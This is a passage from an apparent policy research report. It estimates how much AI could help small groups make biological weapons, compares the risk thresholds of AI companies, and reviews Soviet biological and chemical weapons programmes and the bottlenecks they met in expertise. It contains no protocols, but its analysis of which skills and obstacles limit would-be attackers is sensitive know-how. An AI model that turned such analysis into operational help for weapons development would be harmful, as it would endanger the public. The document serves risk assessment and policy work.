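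If every group able to meet B can also meet C, because both need the same skill, the chance of meeting both is 0.1 instead of the 0.02 it would be under independence, and the overall chance rises from 0.009 to 0.045. Help with C alone would then not raise the overall chance, since every group that meets B can already meet C. Righetti makes a similar point about surgeons. A surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably a good one, and so has a better than average chance at the eleventh. In his model, he therefore estimates how many of the people who could already succeed in a laboratory would also succeed in the real world. He makes this adjustment by judgement rather than with a formula.

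A group may also try more than once. If each attempt had a 0.009 chance of success, ten independent attempts would give about a 9 per cent chance of at least one success, and at 0.036 per attempt, about 31 per cent. But the attempts may not be independent, because a group that lacks a skill may fail each time for the same reason, or it may learn from each failure. Many people also give up. Righetti estimates that about 32 per cent of those who put in at least a month of work would persist for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. The forecasters and biosecurity experts he surveyed expected most successes among science graduates to come from the few who kept going for a year or more. He infers that AI would raise the overall success rate by much only if it helped people who now stop after three to six months.

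The number of groups that try matters as much as their chance of success. If 100 groups each had a 0.009 chance, we would expect 0.9 successes. If AI led another 100 such groups to try without changing anyone's skill, the expected number of successes would double, just as if AI had doubled each group's chance.

Finally, the example ignores detection. If hiring the recruit brought a 30 per cent chance of exposure that ended the project, the overall chance would fall from 0.036 to about 0.025. A model that gave the same help without that risk would keep it at 0.036, which is the advantage the staffing claim describes. But people who work alone can also expose themselves. In the studies Righetti reviews, the share of lone terrorists who disclosed something about their plans ranged from about a fifth to three-quarters, partly because the researchers counted different things. Detection is also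 one reason Anthropic gives chemical weapons a lower priority than biological ones. It expects that a chemical catastrophe would take many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to intervene before the total harm became catastrophic.

### From a test result to a yearly risk

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, built a model that includes several of these missing factors. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who make a virus and start an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. He chose such small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to help them. The model leaves out states and larger organisations, and he suggests treating its results as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

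The calculation multiplies six quantities. The first is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. The second is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and the third is the share of that group who would also overcome real-world obstacles such as the police. The fourth is the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates these quantities from past cases, comparisons with other crimes, interviews, and a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

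A capability test affects the calculation by changing one or more of the six. Righetti imagines a randomised trial in which AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. He also imagines that expert judges find AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. With both results in the model, the share of STEM graduates who could do the laboratory work rises from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. The estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent a year to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The death figures are averages over many possible years, in most of which no attack would succeed.

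Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. With the AI help, their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The uncertainty is very large. Righetti's 90 per cent range is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI help and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. Both ranges include much of the same uncertainty about how many people would try and how often a release would spread, so their overlap does not mean that the AI help might make no difference.

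Multiplying his central values gives a risk of about 0.17 per cent a year without the AI help and 1.4 per cent with it, fairly close to the results of his full simulation, which draws each value from a range. People with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about 70 per cent of the risk without the AI help. With it, their share falls to about 17 per cent, and more than 60 per cent comes from STEM graduates, who outnumber them by more than 100 to one in his estimates.

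Part of the increase is unrelated to skill, because Righetti's scenario also doubles the share of people without doctorates who would try in a given year. If that share stayed the same, the multiplication would give about 0.8 per cent instead of 1.4. Laboratory trials cannot test the assumed doubling, and Righetti rates the evidence on how many people would try as low. He also reports wide disagreement about present laboratory skill. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a laboratory biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. The method is therefore much more useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about than for producing a number that either should trust.

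### Are novices the wrong people to worry about?

In his interview with Wiblin, Moulange argues that work on AI and biological risk has focused too much on novices. He and his colleagues sorted possible attackers into five types: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups that are somewhat, moderately or highly capable. They concluded that AI gives the most uplift to people roughly in the middle, such as PhD students and other skilled individuals, who know enough to use the help but cannot already do everything themselves. In January 2026, Moulange said researchers had looked for uplift among novices and had not really found it, but were finding it among trained people. His evidence includes Anthropic's research, in which biologists with PhD-level training did better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI.

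Wiblin described the idea as an S-shaped curve, with the chance of success plotted against expertise. The curve is flat at the low end, where people fail however much coaching they get, and at the high end, where they would succeed anyway. Advice makes the most difference on the steep part in between. Novices have plenty of headroom, but they may lack so many things that supplying one of them achieves little.

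The steep part also moves depending on how hard the task is. For the simplest attacks, including some chemical ones, novices might gain most because trained people would not need the help. For science that nobody has yet done, perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to benefit. "The middle" is therefore not a fixed group of people, and testing one group on one task cannot show who gains most in general.

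Newer evidence only partly supports Moulange. Zhang and colleagues later reported large gains for novices, which weakens the claim that nobody had found novice uplift, but those gains were on computer-based tasks, not at the bench. Under Righetti's central values, the yearly risk would rise from 0.17 per cent to about 0.29 per cent if AI doubled the laboratory success of people with doctorates and helped nobody else. It would reach about 0.57 per cent if AI gave STEM graduates the extra ten percentage points and helped nobody else. A model that fails to help novices can thus still add substantially to the risk, but real uplift for novices would probably matter more because there are so many of them. Moulange thinks researchers measure expert uplift too little, but he does not want them to stop measuring novice uplift.

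### Where companies draw the line

AI companies' own thresholds follow a similar division. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Its novices are people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate STEM degree, so they have far more technical training than an average member of the public. The novice threshold covers models that could significantly help these people to make or obtain, and then use, known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

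Anthropic's expert threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model would cross it by replacing the scarce human expertise needed to build them. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team do work that otherwise requires recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The definition combines the claim that AI lets capable teams build more harmful weapons with the claim that it replaces specialists they would have to recruit.

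The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. According to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the work without human intervention. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, and must also do so during development if the model is Critical. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

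Both companies judge how much a model helps by comparing it with earlier tools. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's expert threshold gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A fixed baseline matters because if companies compared each model only with its predecessor, many small increases in helpfulness could add up to a large increase in danger without any model crossing the threshold.

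Anthropic's two thresholds do not clearly cover Moulange's middle group. One concerns people with basic backgrounds and the other concerns new weapons. If the thresholds are read literally, a model would cross neither if it helped people with doctorates make a known weapon but was of little use to anyone with less training. This gap matters less once a company treats the novice threshold as crossed, because the resulting restrictions on dangerous answers also affect trained users.

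Anthropic has changed the upper threshold more than once. In March 2025, it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of changes. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the new wording excludes other routes to the same harm. For instance, a model might make an ordinary team much faster without replacing any particular specialist.

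Companies also treat thresholds as crossed before they have proof. OpenAI applied its High safeguards as a precaution when it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, though it said in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the novice threshold by August 2026, according to a summary of its risk report posted on the investment platform Webull. Anthropic did not say that the models could replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons.

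## Programme histories: the Soviet biological weapons programme

Carus (2014), in *Book Review The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the Soviet biological weapons programme the largest and most sophisticated in the world. It had tens of thousands of staff and could recruit the best graduates of a very large country, so any difficulties that persisted were probably not due to a simple shortage of scientists. The Soviet record is therefore useful for identifying what else a programme needs, although much of it remains secret.

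### Shortages the state made for itself

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides the programme into two generations. The first began with a secret decree in 1928 and used disease-causing organisms found in nature. Trained people were available. Epidemics had devastated Russia during the First World War and the civil war, and by 1928 the civilian health authority ran at least 35 institutions in fields such as microbiology and epidemiology. The decree gave that authority military tasks as well.

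The government then created its own shortage of microbiologists. Many able ones fell victim to Stalin's purges in the late 1930s, including Yakov Fishman, the programme's founder. The secret police also arrested microbiologists to get their expertise cheaply, and put them to work in prison research groups. Some willingly stayed on at the same institutions after their release. Zilinskas presumes that enough microbiologists survived to keep the programme active, but he has no staff records to confirm it.

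Soviet biology then suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had the political support to silence his opponents. As a result, few people had up-to-date training by the end of the 1960s, and according to Carus, the Soviets lacked the scientific skill to develop reliable agents. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one by the 1960s, despite starting 20 years earlier.

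Some biologists saw the armed forces as a way to rebuild their field. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent and politically connected biochemist, wrote an influential paper on the need to use the latest biotechnology for weapons. Zilinskas and Carus both describe scientists who used military interest to get money for a field that had fallen behind the West's. The programme's second generation was thus partly a remedy for the shortage of expertise. The leadership approved it by secret decree in 1971, shortly before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and continued it in breach of the treaty after 1975.

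### Biopreparat and its neighbours

Biopreparat, founded in 1973, was nominally a civilian organisation. Its institutes and factories reported to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, and many made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, its hidden task was to manage a programme code-named Ferment, which applied genetic engineering to disease-causing organisms.

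The Ministry of Defence and a secret council of several agencies directed the programme. The ministry's 15th Directorate funded Biopreparat, supervised its work and coordinated it with the military's own institutes. The KGB, the state security service, guarded the sites and spied on the staff. Other ministries kept separate offices for their share of the work to hide it from most of their employees.

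Smithson's 2025 study, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, gives the fullest recent breakdown of the workforce. Many of the study's organisational details come from a book by Ken Alibek, a military doctor and former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992.

| Part of the programme | Facilities | Staff in weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | just under 40 | about 30,000 |
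| Ministry of Defence (15th Directorate) | a dozen or so | about 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | 6 | about 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | about a dozen | no figure |
| Academy of Sciences | 5 | no figure |
| Whole programme | 40 to 50 | about 65,000 |

Published totals differ mainly because they cover different things. A figure of 30,000 covers Biopreparat alone and excludes employees who did only civilian work. *Prepared Statement of Amy E. Smithson, PhD* (Smithson, 2013), testimony to the US Congress, put the workforce of the whole programme at over 60,000, including the 10,000 who worked on agents against crops and livestock. The two totals are consistent, but both are Smithson's, so neither independently confirms the other.

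The breakdown is also not fully consistent. The separate counts of facilities add up to about 75, well above the stated total of 40 to 50, so the sources probably used different definitions. Smithson also writes that the 15th Directorate supplied most of Biopreparat's staff, which is hard to reconcile with a directorate of 15,000 unless some people appear in two rows. The numbers are best read as rough orders of magnitude. They are not a count of people who could have made a weapon, because they include technicians and engineers as well as scientists, and most staff saw only a small part of the work.

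### Joining without knowing why

Biopreparat and its partners recruited top scientists from the country's leading universities. A few learned the purpose of the work at the start, but most accepted what looked like an ordinary research post, such as one studying how a bacterium causes disease. They found it odd that managers told them not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and noticed unusual security at nearby buildings. Many grew suspicious but did not dare to ask.

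Smithson describes four levels of access, each requiring a new promise of secrecy. Scientists at the first level knew only their own research topic. Managers admitted some to the second level, where they heard that the work was for defence against an aggressive American programme. Those at the third level learned that it was offensive and received an overview of some projects. Those at the fourth received details of particular weapons and some of the connections between them. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute, and only top staff such as Alibek could get information about the whole programme.

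The state kept its scientists through privilege and fear. They earned good pay and could use shops and holiday resorts closed to other citizens, and the best won awards and promotions. They also lived in remote, closed cities that did not appear on maps, and very few could travel abroad. Many objected to the work in private, including one who vomited within minutes of learning what it was for, but they believed they could not leave without severe consequences.

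With these methods, the programme easily attracted able people in the 1970s and 1980s. Western scientists who later visited Biopreparat's sites were appalled by the purpose of the work but admired what the staff had achieved with often second-rate equipment. However, the recruits were experts in civilian science, and hardly any had worked on weapons before.

### What secrecy cost and what it protected

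The first senior member of the programme to defect was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who went to Britain in October 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat was founded. According to the Arms Control Association, outsiders knew very little about the programme between 1972 and 1989. American intelligence agencies had suspicions, and in the 1980s they named at least seven military facilities and worked out the role of the supervising council, but the CIA's head of arms control thought that their estimates went beyond the evidence. An anthrax leak from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in 1979, but it did not settle the matter, as Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years.

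It is unclear how much of this success came from keeping staff ignorant. Closed borders, censorship of everything before publication and constant KGB surveillance would have made it hard for even a scientist who knew the whole programme to tell anyone abroad. The internal barriers were also imperfect, as Zilinskas reports that Biopreparat scientists picked up restricted information from military colleagues while working or relaxing together. When Pasechnik did leave, his account was enough to overturn the British and American belief that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

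But staff were limited in what they could learn from one another. In her reply to reviewers of her book, in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that innovative Soviet facilities made real advances that never spread to the rest of the programme. Scientists who believed the work was defensive were also badly placed to notice problems that mattered only for its real purpose.

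The size of this loss is harder to establish. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence is that two decades of expansion after 1972 produced no weapons based on genetically engineered agents. Smithson disagrees, writing that some altered agents did become weapons and that the economic collapse of 1991 stopped work on the most novel ones before production. If she is right, secrecy did less damage than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes. Secrecy was also only one of several burdens on the programme, and nobody has found a way to measure its share of the damage.

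Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable, asked how the programme accomplished anything if its structure was, as the book claims, the opposite of what science needs. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists in a sprawling system could avoid some of Moscow's interference, whereas those in Iraq's much smaller programme could not avoid Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists were far from free, since the KGB, the Communist Party and the state trade unions had people in every facility. She credited the successes to some facility directors and political figures who got round these obstacles. This partly supports Hymans's point, because a director can only get round the rules if the system leaves some room to do so. They agree that the programme had capable scientists, but in these years it lacked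 an organisation that let them learn from each other.

### The transfer to Stepnogorsk

The best-known example of how a lack of experience can hinder a weapons programme is the transfer of an anthrax weapon from Russia to Stepnogorsk, a production plant in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the sequence of events in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

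A Russian institute had designed the weapon that the Stepnogorsk plant was to produce. The plant's staff received extensive protocols and samples of the agent, but they could not make the weapon with these alone. A team of scientists from the institute then came to work alongside them and filled the gaps in their knowledge. The staff still needed three more years of experiments and tests to adapt the process to Stepnogorsk, because the infrastructure, surroundings and workers' knowledge there differed from those in Russia. The transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

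By subtraction, the failed start and the visit took about two years. During that time Stepnogorsk had trained staff but lacked people who had already done this work. The following three years are more surprising, because the originating team had already taught the plant's workers what it could. The workers still had to go through local trial and error that nobody could have done for them in advance. Adaptation therefore accounted for more of the time than missing knowledge did, although most retellings of the case stress the latter.

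In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel draws a similar conclusion from her study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan. She traces the necessary skills to the workers' accumulated experience. She works closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, so her study is not independent confirmation.

Factors other than missing tacit knowledge could have contributed to the five-year delay. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own account, power shortages were common in Soviet facilities, and supplies were unreliable. Secrecy may also have made it harder for the staff to ask questions before the visitors came. A fair comparison would be a Soviet civilian factory that took over an equally difficult biological process without secrecy. If such a factory also needed four or five years, the delay would reflect conditions in Soviet industry more than the difficulty of making weapons.

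The Stepnogorsk staff also went straight from working with documents and samples to having experienced colleagues in the same building. The case therefore does not show how far they would have got by repeatedly questioning the Russian team from a distance, as some of the laser builders did by telephone. Advice from an AI model is more like that remote questioning than like a protocol, though a model could not have passed on experience that the Russian team had never written down, or done the three years of local testing.

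### Smallpox and the virologists of Vector

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's second case, the Soviet smallpox weapon, followed the same pattern. One institute designed the weapon and another facility received protocols and samples, but its staff could not produce the weapon until the developers came to help in person. She describes this case in much less detail than Stepnogorsk and gives no timetable. It is useful mainly because it involved a virus rather than a bacterium, so the trouble at Stepnogorsk was probably not peculiar to one organism. Still, two transfers within one country's programme are a small sample, and nobody has published a full list of Soviet transfers that would show whether others went smoothly.

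In the 1970s the programme set up a virology centre in Siberia called Vector and staffed it with leading civilian virologists from the region. In her interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that they took about five years to become competent at weapons work, even though scientists from another Soviet weapons institute were training them. These five years are separate from the five at Stepnogorsk, where staff were trying to reproduce a finished process rather than learn a new kind of research.

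Vector is in some ways the stronger evidence that civilian skill does not carry over easily, because its delay cannot be blamed on poor scientists. They lacked experience with weapons, and the state was able to lend them teachers from elsewhere who had it. American veterans, who had no such teachers, recalled needing two decades, which suggests that the help saved a great deal of time. But the Americans started some thirty years earlier, when biology was less advanced, and they were describing the time needed to be ready for use in war.

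Any new laboratory, including a civilian one, also has to install equipment, write safety rules and form teams. Vector would probably have spent some of its five years on this work even if its purpose had been to develop vaccines.

### Who the witnesses were

All these accounts depend on what participants chose to say, and few participants saw the whole programme. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet documents from the time remain classified and that none of the military officers who ran the programme has spoken about it, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Outsiders learned about the programme from scientists and managers in Biopreparat, its civilian part. Even the managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, so their statements on strategy are often second-hand.

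The standard history is a book of more than 900 pages by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, with Jens Kuhn, published in 2012. *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Ludgate, 2012) reports that earlier writers had relied on a few sources, many of them flawed. To improve on their accounts, Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn interviewed former participants and used Russian-language publications that others had ignored. According to CISSM, they also had some papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, which bear more on political decisions than on laboratory work.

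Carus admires the book but lists large gaps in it. It contains nothing on the laboratories that served the intelligence services or on the work of the Ministry of Agriculture, and little on the decades just after the Second World War. It describes only two weapons, and Carus finds it hard to believe that so large a programme had only two. Most of the interviews were with bench scientists and their managers, so the book is better evidence about how people worked in laboratories, which is what matters for the question of expertise, than about what the armed forces had at the end.

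Smithson's 2025 study draws on her visits to 16 Soviet weapons facilities and interviews with more than a hundred of the scientists, so it does not depend on defectors alone. But she takes much of her account of the programme's structure and military plans from Alibek, and there her study conflicts with Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Smithson writes that Soviet plans assigned biological agents to intercontinental missiles, while Leitenberg and Zilinskas maintain that no biological warhead for such a missile ever entered service. Both could be partly right, since the plans may not have led to deployed weapons, but a reader of Smithson's study alone would think the arsenal was more advanced than Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe.

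The CIA and the US Department of Defense concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could or did produce each year. Smithson notes that later visits to Stepnogorsk and other sites revealed an astonishing capacity. This makes his claims about the plants' capacity more plausible but does not confirm how much they actually produced.

Defectors have reasons to make their former work sound important, and the people who question them can believe them too readily or wrongly dismiss them. In 2003 the United States justified a war partly with the account of a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories that turned out not to exist. One of the leading scientists who questioned Alibek made the opposite mistake, dismissing his account of engineered agents as fantasy. Officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American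 programme joined the sessions, apparently because recognising that it was credible took experience of weapons work.

The Russian government, unlike a defector, has an interest in playing down the programme. In 1992 it declared that the programme had never achieved anything of military significance, because its methods, equipment and materials were inadequate. This is hard to reconcile with what British and American inspectors saw at Soviet sites between 1991 and 1994. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that the results were poor for the effort, but her evidence comes from participants in the programme, and she accepts that the Soviet Union produced working weapons.

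For the transfers, the narrowness of the source is a bigger problem than the distortions in Alibek's book. The Stepnogorsk timetable comes from one researcher's work with people who were recalling events years later. Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, notes that the researcher spent two years doing fieldwork in Kazakhstan, so she knew the setting well. The participants had no obvious motive to invent a delay that made them look slow. But they might have remembered the visit more vividly than the months of routine work around it. Another researcher would need the plant's records to check the dates.

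### Factories for war and smaller attacks

Much of the work at Stepnogorsk served mass production for war, which a small group would not attempt. But Stepnogorsk also started with advantages such a group would lack: a finished design, genuine samples and a team of experts who were under orders to help.

Hymans thinks the Soviet case is less reassuring than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests. An attack meant only to kill civilians does not need a weapon that is accurate, predictable and safe for the attacker's own troops, as a battlefield weapon must be. The Sverdlovsk accident happened years before Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the anthrax weapon complete, and Hymans argues that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an accident is not a use of a weapon. By her definition, an effective weapon needs a means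 of delivery that can cause mass casualties, and this agent was still under development.

The dispute is partly about that definition. On the narrower question of harm, Hymans has the better case, because people died from a product its makers considered unfinished. The accident shows that the last stages of Soviet development were not necessary for killing people. But the product came from a military institute in a programme that was already fifty years old, so the accident does not show how much experience someone would need to reach the earlier stage. The Soviet record includes no beginners working alone from whom to estimate this.

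### Why the work stopped

The programme ended mainly for economic and political reasons, not for lack of expertise. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, approved a new five-year plan worth about a billion dollars. By 1991 the economy was collapsing, and spending cuts had almost halted the most advanced research. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, promised to close the programme and cut its budget severely. Military leaders had asked Alibek and other senior staff for reports that would help persuade Yeltsin to continue it in secret.

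At this point the programme was limited by the loss of money and of the head of state's support, rather than by a lack of people or organisation. The institutes still existed and their teams were largely in place, although many of the scientists would soon be short of work. The support may have partly returned. Russia has never let outsiders into its main military biological institutes, and in reports in 2020 and 2025 the American government expressed concern that Russia has kept an offensive programme and is modernising the sites it inherited.

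## Programme histories: Soviet chemical weapons, with Iraq as a comparison

The Soviet Union made chemical weapons from the early 1920s to the early 1990s, under much the same secrecy and central planning as its biological programme. Both programmes eventually produced agents on a very large scale, so tonnage alone cannot show which kind of weapon needed scarcer skills. A better guide is what held the chemical programme back at different times, and whether more or better chemists would have helped.

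### The chemical complex as an employer

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Chemical Overview* describes a secret network of 35 to 40 facilities that involved the army, industry and the health system. The leading research centre was the State Institute of Organic Chemical Technology (GosNIIOKhT) in Moscow. It had about 6,000 employees in four main branches, according to Smithson's *Toxic Archipelago* (1999). The Moscow branch employed 3,500 people, but only 500 to 600 were scientists. About 1,500 people, including some 600 scientists, worked at Shikhany, a closed town on the Volga. The other two branches were smaller, and one was inside a production plant. These figures come from one former employee, Vil Mirzayanov, so they are best read as estimates.

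GosNIIOKhT was thus less than a tenth of the size of the biological programme, which had 65,000 staff. The comparison is a little unfair, because the figure of 6,000 excludes most of the people who made chemical agents in bulk, who worked in factories belonging to the chemical industry. Nerve agents came from plants at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk, and blister agents, which burn the skin and lungs, from Dzerzhinsk. *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How* (Tucker and Vogel, 2000) notes that such facilities typically stood inside large chemical complexes, some of which still sold ordinary products. At one post-war plant, weapons agents made up 35 per cent of production and commercial goods 65 per cent. NTI presents the commercial production as a disguise, but it probably also provided the weapons programme with engineers and operators trained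 on civilian products.

Recruitment worked as it did in the biological programme. Staff at the weapons institutes earned about 25 per cent more than the average Soviet citizen and had subsidised housing and long holidays. Because the state controlled every other employer, it could easily attract chemists on these terms.

After the Soviet collapse, GosNIIOKhT's budget fell to a tenth of its former level, and by 1999 the Moscow branch had shrunk from 3,500 people to 1,500. The Shikhany branch paid no wages that year from March until at least September. The isolation that had helped to keep staff in place now made it hard for senior chemists there to find other work, because the branch was the main employer in the area.

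Russia declared a stockpile of 39,927 tonnes, more than half of the total that states have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The true figure may have been higher, since Soviet weapons scientists and Western intelligence agencies had estimated 50,000 to 70,000 tonnes. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* reported that Russia finished destroying the declared stocks in 2017.

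### Were skilled people ever the limit?

A lack of expertise may have limited the Soviet programme at the beginning. In the First World War, Russia made only 3,650 of the roughly 150,000 tons of chemical agents that the combatants produced, and it never managed to make mustard gas, a failure NTI attributes to its technical backwardness. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from making chemical weapons, later agreed to help build facilities on Soviet soil in return for being allowed to produce some there, and German scientists taught Soviet colleagues better methods at Shikhany. Meanwhile, Stalin's first five-year plan invested heavily in heavy industry, and the Soviet share of world chemical production rose from 5 per cent in 1929 to 18.5 per cent in 1936. By the 1930s the programme had caught up with those of other industrial powers. Because the German training and the industrial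 expansion came at about the same time, nobody can say which mattered more.

The next big advance came near the end of the Second World War, when the Red Army seized a German nerve agent factory in what is now Poland and shipped it to Stalingrad. The Soviet Union began producing the nerve agent tabun in 1946 and had it in its inventory by 1948. Stepnogorsk, by contrast, took five years to reproduce an anthrax weapon, even with help from the weapon's designers. This suggests that chemical weapons are easier to reproduce, but the Soviet chemists had received a complete factory, whereas Stepnogorsk had to adapt the process to its own plant. Equipment can replace much of the skill its users would otherwise need, as the PCR machine did for biologists.

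Industrial production of sarin, another nerve agent that German chemists had discovered, did not begin until 1959, 13 years after tabun. Sarin may have been much harder for Soviet chemists to make, or Soviet commanders may have wanted it less because they spent part of the 1950s preparing for a war in which nuclear weapons would dominate.

The Red Army did not use chemical weapons to stop the German advance in 1941, for logistical and political reasons that more chemists would not have changed. German intelligence estimated that Soviet factories were making 8,000 tons of agent a month before the invasion, but the Soviet chemical troops were too disorganised to move their stocks, and the Germans overran the forward stores. Stalin also feared German retaliation and did not want to offend the American president, Franklin Roosevelt, whose help he needed.

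The best evidence that expertise limited the mature programme comes from its attempts at new weapons. In the 1970s, Soviet scientists tried and failed to develop *binary* weapons, in which two less toxic components combine only after launch. They tried again in the 1980s with a secret project called Foliant, which led to the nerve agents known as novichok ("newcomer"). By then the Soviet Union had the largest chemical warfare infrastructure in the world, so a lack of factories probably doesn't explain the first failure. A few specialists with the right ideas may have made the difference, although NTI does not say why the second attempt succeeded.

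Neglecting safety also delayed the project. Waller's December 1993 article *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* recounts that managers wanted to finish testing in time to compete for the 1987 Lenin Prize, a high state honour, and pressed scientists to ignore safety rules. A leak poisoned one chemist, Andrei Zheleznyakov. He did not go to the institute's medical unit, because staff regarded reporting an accident as close to treason against the chief who would take the blame. When colleagues took him to hospital anyway, the KGB told his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage. The project stopped for a year. Zheleznyakov spent months in hospital and died in 1993.

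An institute that punishes people for reporting accidents makes it harder to learn from accidents. The chemists therefore seem to have worked under pressures similar to those in the biological programme. They still succeeded, so bad management slowed the work but did not stop it.

Political leaders decided when bulk production ended. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop making chemical weapons. In October of that year, 110 foreign experts inspected Soviet munitions at Shikhany, but their hosts did not show them the novichok agents. According to CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019), Gorbachev secretly gave the Lenin Prize in April 1991 to GosNIIOKhT's director, Viktor Petrunin, and two generals for developing those agents and producing them in a pilot plant.

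### Mirzayanov and the limits of loyalty

Vil Mirzayanov had worked in the chemical weapons complex for 26 years when he made the secret programme public. His first article appeared in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991. A second, written with the environmental activist Lev Fedorov, appeared in September 1992 and led to his arrest. He spent 11 days in prison and was then held under house arrest on a charge of revealing state secrets. In March 1993 the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a secret decree that retroactively made the disclosures a crime. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994, and Mirzayanov later moved to the United States.

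The government made his story more believable by prosecuting him for giving away secrets, since it could have dismissed a false account as invention. Joshua Lederberg, then president of the New York Academy of Sciences, made this argument at the time. Russia did not declare the novichok compounds when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and CISSM noted in 2019 that Russia had never admitted to having them.

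The case suggests that the Soviet state was better at retaining its chemists than at winning their loyalty. Mirzayanov stayed for decades and spoke out only as the state was losing its power to punish him. Others followed, including Vladimir Uglev, one of the chief designers of the new agents, who published his own account in early 1993, relying on his immunity as a local councillor. His institute dismissed him and the security ministry opened an investigation. Both men objected to the purpose and secrecy of the work, and neither described an institute that could not find competent chemists.

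It is unclear how many colleagues agreed with the dissidents. At Shikhany, the heads of a military laboratory asked scientists to support lifting the immunity of another councillor, Vladimir Petrenko. He had accused the army of exposing him to a chemical agent during a test of protective clothing. His opponents said every scientist voted against him, while his supporters said 800 of the 1,100 voters sided with him. Waller wrote as an advocate for the dissidents, so his article is better evidence of how the state treated them than of what most staff thought.

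The affair also shows that a discontented weapons scientist will not necessarily sell his skills. These men went to journalists and risked prison. Mirzayanov later campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he had at first criticised. In a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he said that seeing the Russian complex from the inside had convinced him of the need for a ban. But people who speak out are easier to count than people who sell their skills quietly, and some insiders came under suspicion. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, one of the two generals who shared the Lenin Prize, later ran Russia's chemical disarmament and lost that post in 1994 amid allegations of illegal sales to Syria.

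### Iraq: two programmes under one government

Iraq allows a better comparison of chemical and biological weapons, because the same government ran both programmes in the same decade. From 1987, a military industry commission led by Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, oversaw both. The same state company built their main sites, and the biological research group began work at Al Muthanna, the main chemical weapons complex.

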